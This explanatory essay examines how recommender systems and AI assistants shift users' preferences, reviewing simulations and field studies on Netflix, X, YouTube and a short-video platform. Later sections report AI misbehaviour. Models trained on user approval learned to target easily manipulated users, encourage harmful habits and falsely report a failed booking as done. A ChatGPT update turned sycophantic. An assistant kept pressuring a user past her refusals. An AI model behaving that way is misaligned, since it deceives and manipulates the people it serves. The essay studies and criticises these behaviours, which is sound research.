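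Intention requires more than that. The Q-learning program estimates how many clicks will follow each choice, given the user's record so far. It has no explicit model of anyone's opinions, and it shows right-wing posts because in training they tended to come before a run of clicks. In the experiments with population-based training, each program was optimised only for immediate reward, and the copying process produced behaviour that looked far-sighted. An AI assistant that reasoned in words about how to make a user more dependent on it would come much closer to intention. So would a company that noticed the polarising pattern in its logs and kept it because it was profitable.

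### When is it manipulation?

Kasirzadeh and Evans call it "manipulation" when a system shifts people's opinions as part of a strategy to raise long-term engagement. That seems too broad, because it would include a news service that kept its readers by giving them good evidence. Krueger and colleagues say they don't want to prevent changes that come from good arguments or evidence.

A more useful definition is that a system manipulates someone if it acts as it does because this changes what they want, and if the change depends on bypassing their judgement, for example by misleading them or exploiting a weakness. The first condition doesn't require a conscious intention, and it can be tested with the comparison that Kasirzadeh and Evans propose.

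Ruth's original thermostat didn't manipulate her, because her change of taste played no part in its choices. The thermostat that planned 150 days ahead meets the first condition, and it would probably meet the second if nobody had told her that its plan relied on her giving up. The simulated political feed would be manipulative if it did the same to real people, because they wouldn't know that it was showing them the other side's posts to make them keener on their own side.

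Clickbait is harder to classify. The headline deceives readers, but its purpose is to get one click, not to change what they want, and the loss of trust that follows hurts the system. Diana's trainer influences her too, but if it openly tells her that it is nudging her because she may enjoy exercise once she starts, she can judge that for herself. She may still find the nudging annoying or paternalistic.

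Whether Bob was manipulated depends on what the system showed him and why. He was if the theories were false and the system chose them because he would find them hard to resist. But if the system had instead shown him well-documented reports of corruption in his city, which he had preferred not to hear about, that would not have been manipulation, even though the scores could be exactly the same.

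## How can anticipation hold people to what they used to want?

A designer could have a system serve only the preferences its users started with, so that it gains nothing by changing what they want. A video service that turned Maya into a gaming fan would then get no credit for satisfying her new interest. But this rule can produce lock-in, holding people to their old preferences even when they have changed for good reasons that have nothing to do with the system.

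Lock-in can affect either the person or the system's record of them. A system may keep someone as they were, for example by talking them out of their doubts. Or someone may change while the system goes on using an old record, as may have happened in the Californian homes where people never changed the factory schedules. Asking people what they want now would reveal an outdated record, because their answers wouldn't match it, but it wouldn't reveal that a system had kept them the same, because their answers would still match.

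### Scoring everything by the first preferences

Carroll and colleagues call the designer's rule *initial reward*. In their dynamic-reward model, the system maximises

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_0}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

The subscript is θ₀ at every step, so everything that happens later is scored according to the user's state of mind on the first day. Developers can end up with something close to this if they record what a person wants and then train a system to score well against that record. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot. If Charlie approves of unhealthy thought patterns when the developers record his preferences, training will favour a chatbot that encourages those patterns, even if he would later have come to question them.

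The objective protects Bob from the conspiracy theories if he starts as his original self. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system records his preferences, the best policy under that objective is to keep showing him the theories. If a long talk with his sister then brings him back to his original self, the best policy is to turn him into a conspiracy theorist again, because the objective still uses the preferences recorded earlier.

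A system can also keep someone's preferences fixed by withholding the experience that would change them. Carroll and colleagues imagine a cooking video game in which a person and a robot make soup together. The player at first enjoys only delivering soups, but doing a task makes them like it more. Adding a single onion would shift their taste halfway towards adding onions. They would then deliver fewer soups, which is a loss by their original taste. The robot's best policy is therefore to block the player from adding the onion, even when the onion would help the team.

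Retraining the system on fresh preferences works only if those preferences have had a chance to change. If the system has kept Bob a conspiracy theorist, he will give the same answers as before. Suppose he has doubts for one week before the system talks him out of them. If the developers ask for his preferences every 26 weeks, the chance that they ask during that week is only 1 in 26.

### The man who became a poet

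Optimizing for initial reward can also push people away from their initial preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he does become a poet, he will dislike the life.

Derek's initial preferences favour poetry, so the best policy under them is to push him into it and keep him there. He comes to dislike poetry and now scores each step at −10, but this doesn't count against the assistant because it is still judged by his original preferences. Carroll and colleagues point out that an example could make the later unhappiness as severe as we like.

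In their other example, which they admit is rather implausible, a man drinks one unit of water a day but wants to drink two. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for. The system can satisfy his original wish by making him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three. He then drinks two units, as he first wanted, but is worried and disappointed because he missed his new target.

Derek would do better with a system that replanned at each step using his current preferences. It would still push him into poetry but would stop once he disliked poetry. If he gave up writing and his ambition returned, it might push him again. The same change wouldn't help Bob if he were already a conspiracy theorist, because his current preferences would favour the theories too.

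### Six clicks for jazz, four for folk

A system can end up with an outdated picture of a user without influencing them. Suppose Maya likes jazz and folk equally, and has a 50% chance of clicking on any song her music service offers her in either genre. After ten songs of each, she has clicked on six jazz songs and four folk songs. A gap of at least two clicks would appear by chance about half the time, but the service doesn't account for that. It estimates her click rate at 60% for jazz and 40% for folk, and from then on offers only the genre with the higher estimate.

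As the service offers more jazz, its jazz estimate falls towards the true 50%. Its folk estimate stays at 40% because the service has stopped collecting evidence about folk. It will offer folk again only if an unlucky run pulls the jazz estimate below 40%, which has about a 15% chance of ever happening.

Two years later, Maya hears a folk band at a wedding and loves it. She would now click on 80% of folk songs, but the log can't show this. She still clicks on half the jazz, as the service predicts, so a check of its predictions would find nothing wrong. Yet she would click on 30 more songs in every 100 if the service offered her folk instead of jazz. A real service could also learn from her searches, if she thought to search for folk.

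The usual remedy is exploration, which means occasionally offering something other than the current favourite. Suppose that one song in ten comes from the genre with the lower estimate. If the jazz estimate is 50%, then after n more folk songs the folk estimate will on average overtake it when

$$\frac{4 + 0.8\,n}{10 + n} > 0.5$$

This takes four folk songs, or about 40 songs in all. If the old log had 40 clicks from 100 folk songs instead of four from ten, this would take 34 folk songs, or about 340 songs in all. With a long history, the service is therefore slower to detect a change unless it gives recent clicks more weight.

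The table shows how much the service loses or gains by exploring once it has settled on a favourite, if Maya's click rate for jazz stays at 50%.

| Maya's true click rate for folk | Clicks per 100 songs without exploration | Clicks per 100 songs with exploration |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 47 |
| 50% | 50 | 50 |
| 80% | 50 | 77 |

Exploration loses three clicks if Maya has gone off folk and gains 27 if she has come to love it. If we ignore the 40 songs it takes to notice, exploration is worthwhile as long as she is more than a ninth as likely to have come to love folk as to have gone off it.

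Clicks don't fully measure how much a system's experiments bother people. Maya can skip a song she dislikes in a few seconds, but a thermostat that tried 17°C could make Ruth miserable for an afternoon. The direction in which a system experiments matters too. Mozer's lighting controller tried only dimmer settings, so it relied on people to ask for more light.

### When listening changes taste

So far, Maya's taste has changed for reasons unrelated to what the service plays. If hearing a genre makes her like it more, a service with perfectly up-to-date estimates can still narrow her interests. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, studied when this happens. They write μₜ(a) for a user's interest in item a at step t, and measure how far all the user's interests have moved since the start by

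$$D_t = \sqrt{\sum_a \big(\mu_t(a) - \mu_0(a)\big)^2}$$

The user's interest is *weakly degenerate* if D is certain to exceed any limit, even if it later falls back. It is *strongly degenerate* if D eventually passes every limit and stays above it. Maya would change in either case, but her early leanings would have a lasting effect because a slight preference could grow into an obsession.

Suppose Maya's interest in a genre rises by one point each time she clicks on a song in it and falls by one point each time she ignores one. If she clicks on 60% of the jazz songs, her interest in jazz rises by 0.2 points per song on average. As her interest rises, she clicks more often, and at 70% her interest rises by 0.4 points per song. If she clicks on only 40% of the folk songs, her interest in folk falls by 0.2 points per song, and it falls faster as she clicks less.

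Jiang and colleagues prove that weak degeneracy requires only two conditions. The system must keep offering the item forever, and there must be some level of interest above which interest can always rise further and below which it can always fall further. Even someone whose interest nearly always returned to a moderate level could meet the second condition, because rare extreme swings will happen eventually.

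Strong degeneracy is a more worrying result, and its conditions are stricter. Each change in interest must be limited in size, and once interest is extreme, it must keep getting more extreme by at least some fixed amount on average. People who tire of a song after hearing it often enough wouldn't meet the second condition.

Jiang and colleagues simulated five systems that each chose five of 100 items at every one of 5,000 steps. The system that moved interests furthest knew which items the user would gain interest in fastest and always showed those. This strategy also earned the most clicks in the long run, so a company pursuing long-term engagement would have a strong incentive to adopt it. The system that ranked second always knew the user's current interests exactly and showed the top five items. Two systems that had to learn from clicks, and therefore explored, were slower. A system that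 chose at random was slowest, but even it moved interests towards extremes.

When Jiang and colleagues added a little exploration, in the form of random noise, to the system that knew the user's interests, degeneration sped up. It slowed only as they added more noise. Without noise, the system kept showing whatever had started at the top, but a little noise led it to items in which the user's interest could grow faster, and it then stayed with those. The exploration that rescues Maya's folk songs could therefore also help a service find the genre she is most likely to become obsessed with.

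Combining exploration with a growing supply of new items was the most effective remedy in the simulation. A service that runs forever with a fixed supply must show at least one item infinitely often, but if the supply grows at least in proportion to time, the service can limit how often each item appears. Over 10,000 steps, random choice and the learning system that explored more stopped degenerating even when the supply grew more slowly than that. The learning system that explored less stopped only when the supply grew in proportion to time. The two systems with perfect knowledge degenerated at every growth rate tested, because they could ignore the new items.

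It is hard to tell how much this would help real listeners. Jiang and colleagues use "items" to mean categories as well as single songs or videos, and although a music service can add new songs every day, it can't keep adding new genres. They don't measure how much their remedies would reduce clicks, and they assume that interest in one item doesn't affect interest in another.

### A thousand people and their assistants

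A system with an outdated picture of someone can also draw them back towards it. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, simulated this for 1,000 people, each with a personal AI assistant, usually over 10,000 steps. They represent a person's values as 60 numbers, 40 about society as a whole and 20 about a smaller community. Another 60 numbers form a target, the values that would serve the person best in current conditions. The target drifts slowly, and in some runs it also jumps, as it might after a technological breakthrough or an ecological crisis.

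At each step, a person's values shift slightly at random, move towards the average of their neighbours' values in a social network, and move towards the target as the person learns from experience. The assistant also pulls these values towards its own picture of the person, which is a running average of the values they have held.

The strength of the assistant's pull is α, and the speed at which it updates its picture is λ. Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength", though they acknowledge that this isn't standard usage. It measures how strongly an assistant that acts on someone's past values draws them back towards those values. If the target moves at a steady speed v, and we leave out neighbours and chance, the person ends up behind it by

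$$\text{lag} = \frac{\alpha + \lambda}{\lambda\, w}\; v$$

Here w is how fast the person learns from experience. The table uses the simulation's usual values, w = 0.05 and v = 0.002.

| Strength of the pull (α) | Speed of updating (λ) | How far the person lags |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.08 |

A strong pull can triple the lag compared with a weak one, but faster updating can undo the increase. People get little warning of the lag because the assistant's picture of them trails them by only v/λ, or 0.02 when λ is 0.1, however strong the pull is. In the model, people use an assistant less as its picture of them becomes less accurate, but with a gap of 0.02 they still use it 99.8% of the time. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "trust trap" because the person and the assistant agree with each other while both fall behind. A flattering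 assistant could hide even a large gap.

Close alignment to past values hurt most when the target jumped. Tomašev and colleagues counted the steps until people's average success in the new conditions returned to 90% of its earlier level. Recovery took much longer when the strength of the pull (α) was above 0.25 and λ was below 0.1. After one extreme jump, people with a weak pull (α = 0.1) recovered quickly, while those with a strong pull (α = 0.5) stayed far from the target and kept using their assistants.

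Tomašev and colleagues describe the second group as trapped, but the group may only have been slow. With the usual settings, the model's equations imply that the remaining gap shrinks by a little under two thirds about every 130 steps, and the run ended 120 steps after the jump.

The harm could also spread beyond individuals. Laws and institutions partly follow what people value, so Tomašev and colleagues tested a version of the model in which the target also partly follows people's values. If institutions respond to people as fast as people learn from experience, the target moves at half the speed that outside events alone would give it, even with no pull from assistants. With λ at 0.1, that fraction falls to a third when α is 0.1 and to a seventh when α is 0.5.

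These results are better evidence of how the parts of the model interact than of how much real assistants slow people down. When the world changes steadily, the assistant's pull causes lag and has no benefit in the model, so less of it is always better. Tomašev and colleagues suggest weakening the pull whenever someone is far from the target, but a real assistant would have to guess where the target was.

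### What if people want to stay the same?

Many people like their lives as they are, and someone who has loved jazz for forty years may find one folk song in ten a nuisance. People also deliberately limit their own future choices. Alice presumably asked her assistant to refuse unhealthy food because she expected to be tempted. If it gives her whatever she wants in the moment, it will fail her when she is tempted.

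Holding on to old values can also protect people. In the simulation, moving towards the target is always right, which Tomašev and colleagues concede is a serious limitation. If a society were drifting towards weaker protection of human rights, people whose assistants held them to their earlier values might resist the change for longer, but the simulation would count their resistance as a failure to adapt.

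So stable preferences aren't a problem in themselves. But Maya never asked her music service to stop offering folk, and the player in the cooking game never asked the robot to keep onions away. Alice did ask, knowing she was limiting her own later choices. A service could let the jazz lover do the same with a setting that turns exploration off.

It also matters what the user asked for. Alice asked her assistant to refuse certain orders, not to keep her afraid of illness so that she would never want to place them. Initial reward would favour frightening her if this made her eat better, unless her initial preferences also counted the fear as bad.

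A commitment can also outlive its purpose. Alice's doctor may tell her she has recovered, or she may want to order a burger for a friend. Her assistant could let the request lapse after three months unless she renewed it. But her renewal would be weak evidence of what she wants if the assistant had spent those months keeping her from changing her mind. Bob the conspiracy theorist could ask a system to keep showing him the theories and ignore any doubts he had later, and he would probably renew that request every time. Anyone who would honour Alice's request but refuse Bob's has to explain why her earlier self has authority over her later one and his doesn't.

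## Has influence on real users been measured?

The recommender that polarised its users and the assistants that held people to old values existed only in simulations, where researchers decided in advance how the simulated people would change. In studies of real people, researchers first have to find out whether anyone changed.

Suppose Maya's video service fills her feed with gaming streams for a month. She may watch them because they are at the top, then go back to cooking videos as soon as the streams disappear. If so, the service changed what she chose but not what she likes. If she goes looking for gaming streams after the month ends, her taste has probably changed too. She might be glad to have found a new hobby, or she might regret the time she spends on it.

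In large experiments, researchers have measured changes in users' choices well and changes in their opinions fairly well, but they have rarely asked whether users endorse those changes. A company can measure a change in choices from its logs if it has a comparison group. To measure a change in opinions, researchers usually have to ask people, ideally some time after the system has stopped. To learn whether people endorse a change, they would have to ask about the change itself.

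### What Netflix's recommendations add

When Maya watches a film that Netflix recommended, she might have watched it anyway, because Netflix recommends films it expects her to like. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, tried to separate the effect of the recommendation from the viewer's own taste. They used the viewing records of about 2 million American users over 35 days in early 2025, when about 7,000 titles were available. In their model, a user watches one title a day or nothing, and each title's appeal is

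$$\text{appeal} = \text{fit with the viewer's taste} + \text{bonus if recommended} + \text{chance}$$

The model infers taste from what the person has watched so far. The bonus depends on the title and its position on the home page. Netflix's software adds a little randomness to its recommendations, so two people with similar histories sometimes get different ones, and the difference in what they watch shows how large the bonus is. This works only if the model accounts for all the information the software had about them.

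Netflix tested the model in a five-week randomised experiment with eight groups of about a million users each. In each group, it gave one category, such as films or unscripted shows, more space at the expense of others. When a title became less visible, some of its viewers moved to other titles and some watched nothing. The model's predictions of where they went correlated at 0.86 with what happened.

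Zielnicki and colleagues then used the model to simulate replacing Netflix's recommendations with simpler ones.

| Replacement | Change in how often people watch anything | Change in how concentrated viewing is on a few titles |
|---|---|---|
| Titles chosen at random | −16% | −2.5% |
| The most popular titles for everyone | −12% | +42.5% |
| A personalised method typical of 2015 | −4% | +37.5% |

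Even with random recommendations, people would watch 84% as often as they do now. They could still search for titles, and the row of unfinished shows would still be on the home page. Nobody in the experiment received a random home page, so the accuracy of these figures depends on the model. Zielnicki and colleagues think the figures probably underestimate the drop in viewing, because people would come to trust a bad home page less.

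The model also shows why a recommender looks more influential in a log than it is. Suppose that 10 in every 10,000 users would watch a certain film tonight without a recommendation. In the model, recommending a typical title to average users triples the number who watch it, here to 30. But Netflix chooses whom to show the film to. Zielnicki and colleagues compare the chosen people, who see the recommendation, with average users who don't. They attribute only 6.8% of the difference in viewing to the plain effect of the film appearing on the page, 51.3% to the chosen people being keener on the film to begin with, and 41.9% to their stronger response to the recommendation.

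If 20 extra viewers are 6.8% of the difference, the whole difference is about 294. So about 304 of every 10,000 chosen people watch the film, and about 161 of them would have watched it without the recommendation. Someone reading only the log would credit the recommendation with all 304 views, although it caused fewer than half of them.

Netflix's recommendations therefore have a considerable effect on what people watch, and much of that effect comes from showing titles to people who are likely to respond. The study doesn't establish whether recommendations also change people's tastes. Its model lets taste depend on past viewing, so that watching a sports film can make someone more likely to choose a sports series next. But the model uses this to predict choices, and 35 days of records wouldn't show whether a year of recommendations had turned Maya into a gaming fan. Five of the six authors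 worked for Netflix and hold a financial stake in it. They make no precise claims about whether the extra viewing makes people better off.

### A reminder to go to bed

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) gives evidence that a brief change in a feed can have lasting effects. In the spring of 2022, a short-video platform in China with over 400 million daily users asked 28 celebrities to record friendly clips, most under thirty seconds long, telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. The study covered 100,000 users whom the platform had randomly chosen for the campaign and 100,000 whom it had not.

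The platform ranks videos by a score that combines predictions of how long someone will watch a video and whether they will like it or share it. For about a week, the platform added a small bonus to the reminders' scores between 1 am and 5 am for the first group. The bonus stopped for each person once a reminder had appeared in their feed, so the campaign changed at most one of the roughly 400 videos an average user receives in a day.

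That week, people in the campaign group used the app 14.75% more between 1 am and 5 am than people in the other group, and 2.18% more overall. Only 18.5% of the campaign group had received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the other group, so the effect on the people the campaign reached must have been much larger. Luo and colleagues estimated it at about 93% of an average user's late-night use. This doesn't mean these people nearly doubled their own use, because they were already on the app at night, while the average includes the third of users who never opened it at those hours that week.

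The extra late-night use shrank when the bonus ended but was still 3.6% in the eighth week after the campaign. Total use stayed 0.8% to 1.0% higher for about six weeks, after which the groups were no longer distinguishable on that measure.

### Had the algorithm learned, or had people changed?

Luo and colleagues think the algorithm learned about its users from the campaign. The platform may have underestimated how much some people liked celebrity videos, as Maya's music service did with folk. It rarely offered them any, so it got little evidence that its estimate was too low. The reminders provided that evidence, and the platform adjusted people's feeds.

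The rival explanation is that the clips worked on the users. They may have acted as advertisements for celebrity videos, or made people fonder of the app. To tell these explanations apart, Luo and colleagues split viewing in each category into two parts:

$$\text{videos played} = \text{videos recommended} \times \text{share of those that people play}$$

The algorithm directly controls the first part, the recommendations. If it had learned that someone likes celebrities, it should recommend more of what celebrity fans tend to watch, and it did. During the eight weeks after the campaign, games made up a 3.9% larger share of recommendations than in the other group, and books made up a 2.4% smaller share. Across 38 categories, a category's share tended to grow more if it had often appeared alongside celebrity videos in fans' feeds before the campaign.

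People played a larger share of the videos the algorithm offered them in almost every category, and the increase had no clear relation to how closely a category was connected with celebrities. If the clips had worked as advertisements, the increase should have been larger for celebrity videos and similar ones. Luo and colleagues conclude that the algorithm had also become better at choosing videos within each category. They can't fully rule out that people had come to like the app more in general, but they point out that people didn't watch more live broadcasts, which the short-video algorithm doesn't select.

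This is fairly good evidence that the algorithm adapted, but it has weaknesses. Celebrity entertainment gained only 0.6% in the later weeks, far less than games. The category shares also cover the whole day. If people watch more games and fewer book reviews at three in the morning, staying up later would change the mix even if the algorithm had not adapted. Another argument for adaptation is that feeds changed most for people who had previously received a moderate amount of celebrity content, as we would expect if the algorithm's predictions had been least certain for them. But the differences between those people and the rest were too small to be statistically reliable.

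Even if the algorithm adapted to people, the people may have changed too. If a few late nights of celebrity clips had given someone a new taste for them, the algorithm would have learned that taste just as it would an old one it had missed, so the logs can't show which happened. One short clip seems unlikely to have created many new tastes, but eight weeks of a different feed might have.

Luo and colleagues describe the new feed as a better match for people's preferences, but the study measured use rather than sleep or satisfaction. The new videos may just have been harder to stop watching, as in the two-selves model, even for someone who wanted to be asleep by one. The platform's attempt to reduce late-night viewing increased it, so we should be especially cautious about treating the increase as a success. An ordinary test that ended with the campaign would also have missed most of the period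 in which the feed was different.

### Switching a political feed on and off

Researchers can learn little about users' opinions from clicks and hours of use, so they have to survey people as well. In the summer of 2023, X users could choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one that showed the newest posts from accounts they followed. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for an average of seven weeks. They worked without X's cooperation, and 4,965 people completed the final survey.

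About three quarters of the participants had been using the algorithmic feed and the rest the chronological one, so the researchers could test both switching the algorithm on for people who hadn't been using it and switching it off for people who had. The table gives the effects in standard deviations. Positive values for political outcomes mean more conservative or pro-Kremlin views.

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
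|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All the policy and news attitudes combined | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Party loyalty and dislike of the other party | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Switching the algorithm on had a statistically significant effect on every outcome in the table except party loyalty and dislike of the other party. Switching it off had no significant effect on any of them. The effects of switching it on were modest but not trivial. For example, 25.2% of those who switched to the algorithm thought the investigations into Trump were unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The changes seemed to occur mostly among Republicans and independents, though the sample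 was too small to test this reliably.

The algorithm could have shifted opinions just by showing people different posts. Data from a browser extension that some participants installed showed that the algorithmic feed had about 20% more conservative posts, 3% more liberal posts and 58% fewer posts from news organisations than the chronological feed. Switching to the algorithmic feed also made participants more likely to start following conservative activists, by 0.18 standard deviations.

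This could let the influence continue after someone leaves the algorithm. If Maya follows an account because the algorithm promoted it, that account's posts will appear in her chronological feed too. Among people who switched to the algorithm, the chronological feed they could have gone back to contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. People who left the algorithm kept following the same accounts.

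### Do the effects outlast the feed?

Gauthier and colleagues infer from this evidence that the algorithm's effects persist. If the effects were fully reversible, switching the algorithm off should have moved political attitudes by about −0.12. The estimated change was +0.02, with a margin of error of about ±0.04 by rough calculation, so the experiment would probably have detected a full reversal.

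Nobody in the study switched the algorithm on for seven weeks, then switched it off and answered another survey. The people who left the algorithm may have kept opinions it had given them, or it may never have changed their opinions. They had also started on the default setting, while the people who began using the algorithm had previously chosen the chronological feed. Recorded differences such as age and education didn't explain the results, but people who take the trouble to avoid an algorithm may react to it differently. There is more direct evidence that people keep following the same accounts than that they keep the same opinions.

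If Gauthier and colleagues are right, their study also helps explain an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election. Researchers working with Meta, which owns both, replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one. People used the platforms less and saw different political content, but their attitudes didn't measurably change. The algorithms may still have had a political influence that removing them didn't undo, just as taking out Ruth's thermostat in March wouldn't immediately make her want 21°C again.

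The results for X also cover only one platform and one summer. Elon Musk, who owns X, can change its algorithm at any time, and the study took place about a year before he endorsed Trump. The researchers included only people who used X at least several times a month, and the effects are probably smaller among people who use it less.

### Half an hour of slanted videos

Other experiments have changed what people watched without a detectable effect on their opinions. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), Liu, Hu and colleagues built a copy of YouTube with real videos and recommendations about gun control and the minimum wage, and ran four experiments with 8,883 people.

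In three of the experiments, people answered questions about their opinions and came back a week later to watch up to five videos. After each video, they chose the next one from four recommendations. Three of the four took the same side as the video they had just watched for some people, and two did for others. The more slanted version was more slanted than YouTube's own recommendations at the time, to make any effect easier to detect. The fourth experiment tested the idea of a "rabbit hole", in which recommendations become steadily more extreme, by assigning people to sequences of videos that either did this or stayed at the same level.

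The slanted recommendations changed which videos people chose and how long they stayed on the site, but had no detectable polarising effect on their attitudes. The surveys were able to pick up a change, because the starting video the researchers chose did affect people with moderate views.

A viewing session lasted 15 to 30 minutes, much shorter than seven weeks on X or years on YouTube. Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out effects from long exposure, or on small groups of vulnerable people. The results do count against the claim that YouTube's recommendations quickly radicalise people in large numbers. Liu and colleagues also cite an experiment that followed more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users over time. Nudges towards balanced news changed what those people watched, but again didn't detectably change their attitudes.

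These studies differ in more than length, so they don't establish that opinions move only after weeks of exposure. X's algorithm introduced people to unfamiliar accounts they could keep following, while the copy of YouTube offered a few videos on a single subject and nothing to keep following afterward. People may also have already had firm opinions about gun control, and less firm ones about a war or a criminal investigation that was still in the news.

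The effect also depends on which posts the feed promotes. X's own algorithm didn't change how much people disliked the other party, but a different reordering of the feed did. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) describes an experiment on X in which researchers used a browser extension to move posts that expressed hostility to political opponents or to democracy up or down the feed. Moving the posts up made people dislike the other side more, and moving the posts down made people dislike it less. An algorithm designed to promote whatever gets engagement may therefore affect this feeling less than one designed to change it, though it could still do harm in other ways.

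### Would people endorse the change?

None of these results shows whether people are content with how they were influenced. Someone who followed new accounts on X and came to doubt the case for supporting Ukraine might say that the algorithm had finally shown her the other side. She might also be dismayed to learn that a company's ranking software had changed her opinion. Gauthier and colleagues found no significant effect on life satisfaction, but a person can be as satisfied with life as before and still object to how she formed an opinion.

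Researchers have begun to measure outcomes beyond clicks and party loyalty. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) reports an experiment with 9,386 social media users whom survey companies recruited between July and October 2024. The experiment tested five alternative ranking algorithms, four designed to reduce polarisation and one to increase knowledge of the news. The preregistered outcomes included empathy between groups, support for political violence, mental health and experiences on the platform.

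These outcomes are better evidence of whether a feed is good for people than the time they spend on it, but they don't measure endorsement. A feed might make Maya calmer and better informed by hiding the posts of a campaign she cares about, and she might resent it if she found out. The survey in which Twitter users said which tweets they wanted to see came closer to measuring endorsement, but it covered individual tweets, not how months of such tweets had affected the users.

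Even if researchers asked the right question, the system may have influenced the answer, as Alice's assistant influenced hers by soothing her worries about her health. They could record beforehand which changes people would welcome, then compare this with what people say afterwards. None of the experiments on Netflix, X or the copy of YouTube did this.

### Assistants that learn from approval

A feed chooses among things other people have made, while an AI assistant writes its own replies and can adapt every sentence to the reader. Developers often train assistants on user ratings, such as a thumbs up or down. A rating looks closer to endorsement than a click does, because people give it to pass judgement, but they make that judgement in the moment, when the assistant has just been talking to them.

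In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models to win approval from users simulated by other language models. Some of the trained models encouraged harmful habits when the user would reward this, and some claimed that a failed booking had gone through. When only 2% of the simulated users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to recognise them and behaved normally with everyone else. The problem could easily have gone unnoticed in an average approval score or a check of a few hundred ordinary conversations. The study shows that training on approval can produce this behaviour, but it did not measure how real people respond to it.

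Several months later, OpenAI had a related problem with real users. On 25 April 2025, it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, but withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, flattering people and validating their doubts and anger. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

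OpenAI's tests before the launch had looked good, and the users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the model because of the users' reactions. The episode is good evidence that people's immediate approval can favour a model that its own makers consider worse. However, it was not a controlled experiment, since several things changed at once, and OpenAI didn't report how the flattery affected anyone's beliefs or decisions.

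People may also approve of an assistant that has overridden them. *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction* (Yao, 2026) describes an invented employee who has to write a report by morning explaining a serious mistake she made at work. She tells her assistant several times that she is exhausted and doesn't want to write it. Earlier conversations showed how much she fears losing her job, and the assistant treats each refusal as a reason to find a better way to persuade her. She gives in, they finish the report in half an hour, and she is proud of herself and trusts the assistant more.

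Yao calls this "alignment drift" because the assistant's replies follow its accumulated picture of the user more than her latest message. The employee might reply that a good friend would have done the same and that she still has her job, but she would give much the same ratings if the assistant had pushed her into something she had better reasons to refuse. Yao says such scenes are common but gives no data on how often they happen.

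Some data come from Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues used automated methods to examine about 1.5 million conversations with Claude. They looked for signs that a conversation could leave someone with false beliefs, with value judgements that weren't their own, or with a decision that went against their values. For example, a person might ask whether their partner is manipulative, accept the assistant's verdict and send the message it drafted. Severe cases appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but they were more common when people discussed relationships and other personal matters.

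Users tended to rate conversations with this potential more highly than others. But conversations got lower ratings than average when there were signs that someone had acted on the assistant's judgement in place of their own, and some people said they regretted what they had done. So at least some people withdraw their approval once they see the consequences. However, people who seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them kept giving favourable ratings, presumably because they still held the beliefs.

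Only a minority of users give these ratings, and an automated classifier can mistake ordinary advice for undue influence. Sharma and colleagues studied conversations but did not follow users over time, so they can't tell whether someone who was pleased in December was still pleased in June, or whether months of asking Claude what to do had made that person less inclined to decide alone.

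## Which of a person's changing preferences should the system serve?

Suppose Alice asked her AI assistant in June to refuse to order her unhealthy food, and on a Friday evening in September she tells it to forget that request and order her a burger. If the assistant refuses, it overrules the person it is supposed to help, but if it places the order, her June request was pointless, because she made it for evenings like this one.

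The answer may be easy once we know why Alice changed her mind. Her doctor may have told her that she has recovered, which would change her beliefs but not her concern for her health. Or she may be hungry because she skipped lunch. Carroll and colleagues, who devised Alice's case, think that changes in belief or appetite generally shouldn't count as changes in a person's reward function. Someone who has just finished breakfast still likes breakfast, even though they don't want another one. However, current methods for learning what people want can't separate these causes well, so the assistant may register only that Alice now gives a burger a higher score. The case is hardest if she is calm, well informed and not especially hungry, and cares less about her health than she did in June.

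### When a person's possible selves disagree

In the model of Carroll and colleagues, each state of mind θ that a person could reach has its own scores, R_θ. They call a situation *normatively ambiguous* if

$$\text{no single policy maximises } \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\Big] \text{ for every reachable } \theta$$

A state of mind is reachable if at least one policy could bring it about. Bob's situation is ambiguous because the best policy by his original scores never shows him conspiracy theories, while the best policy by his scores as a conspiracy theorist always does. Alice's situation is ambiguous because the policy she preferred in June refuses to order the burger, while the one she prefers in September orders it.

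Even when a person's possible selves agree about a lot, it can still be ambiguous whose preferences the system should serve. In another of the paper's examples, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and an AI system could persuade them either way. Whichever career Taylor took up, they would be glad to have chosen it. The undecided Taylor, the cook and the teacher all agree that staying stuck is the worst outcome, but no single choice is best for all three.

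In an ambiguous situation, a system's objective has to specify whose scores count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to do this.

| Objective | Whose scores count | The case for it | How it fails |
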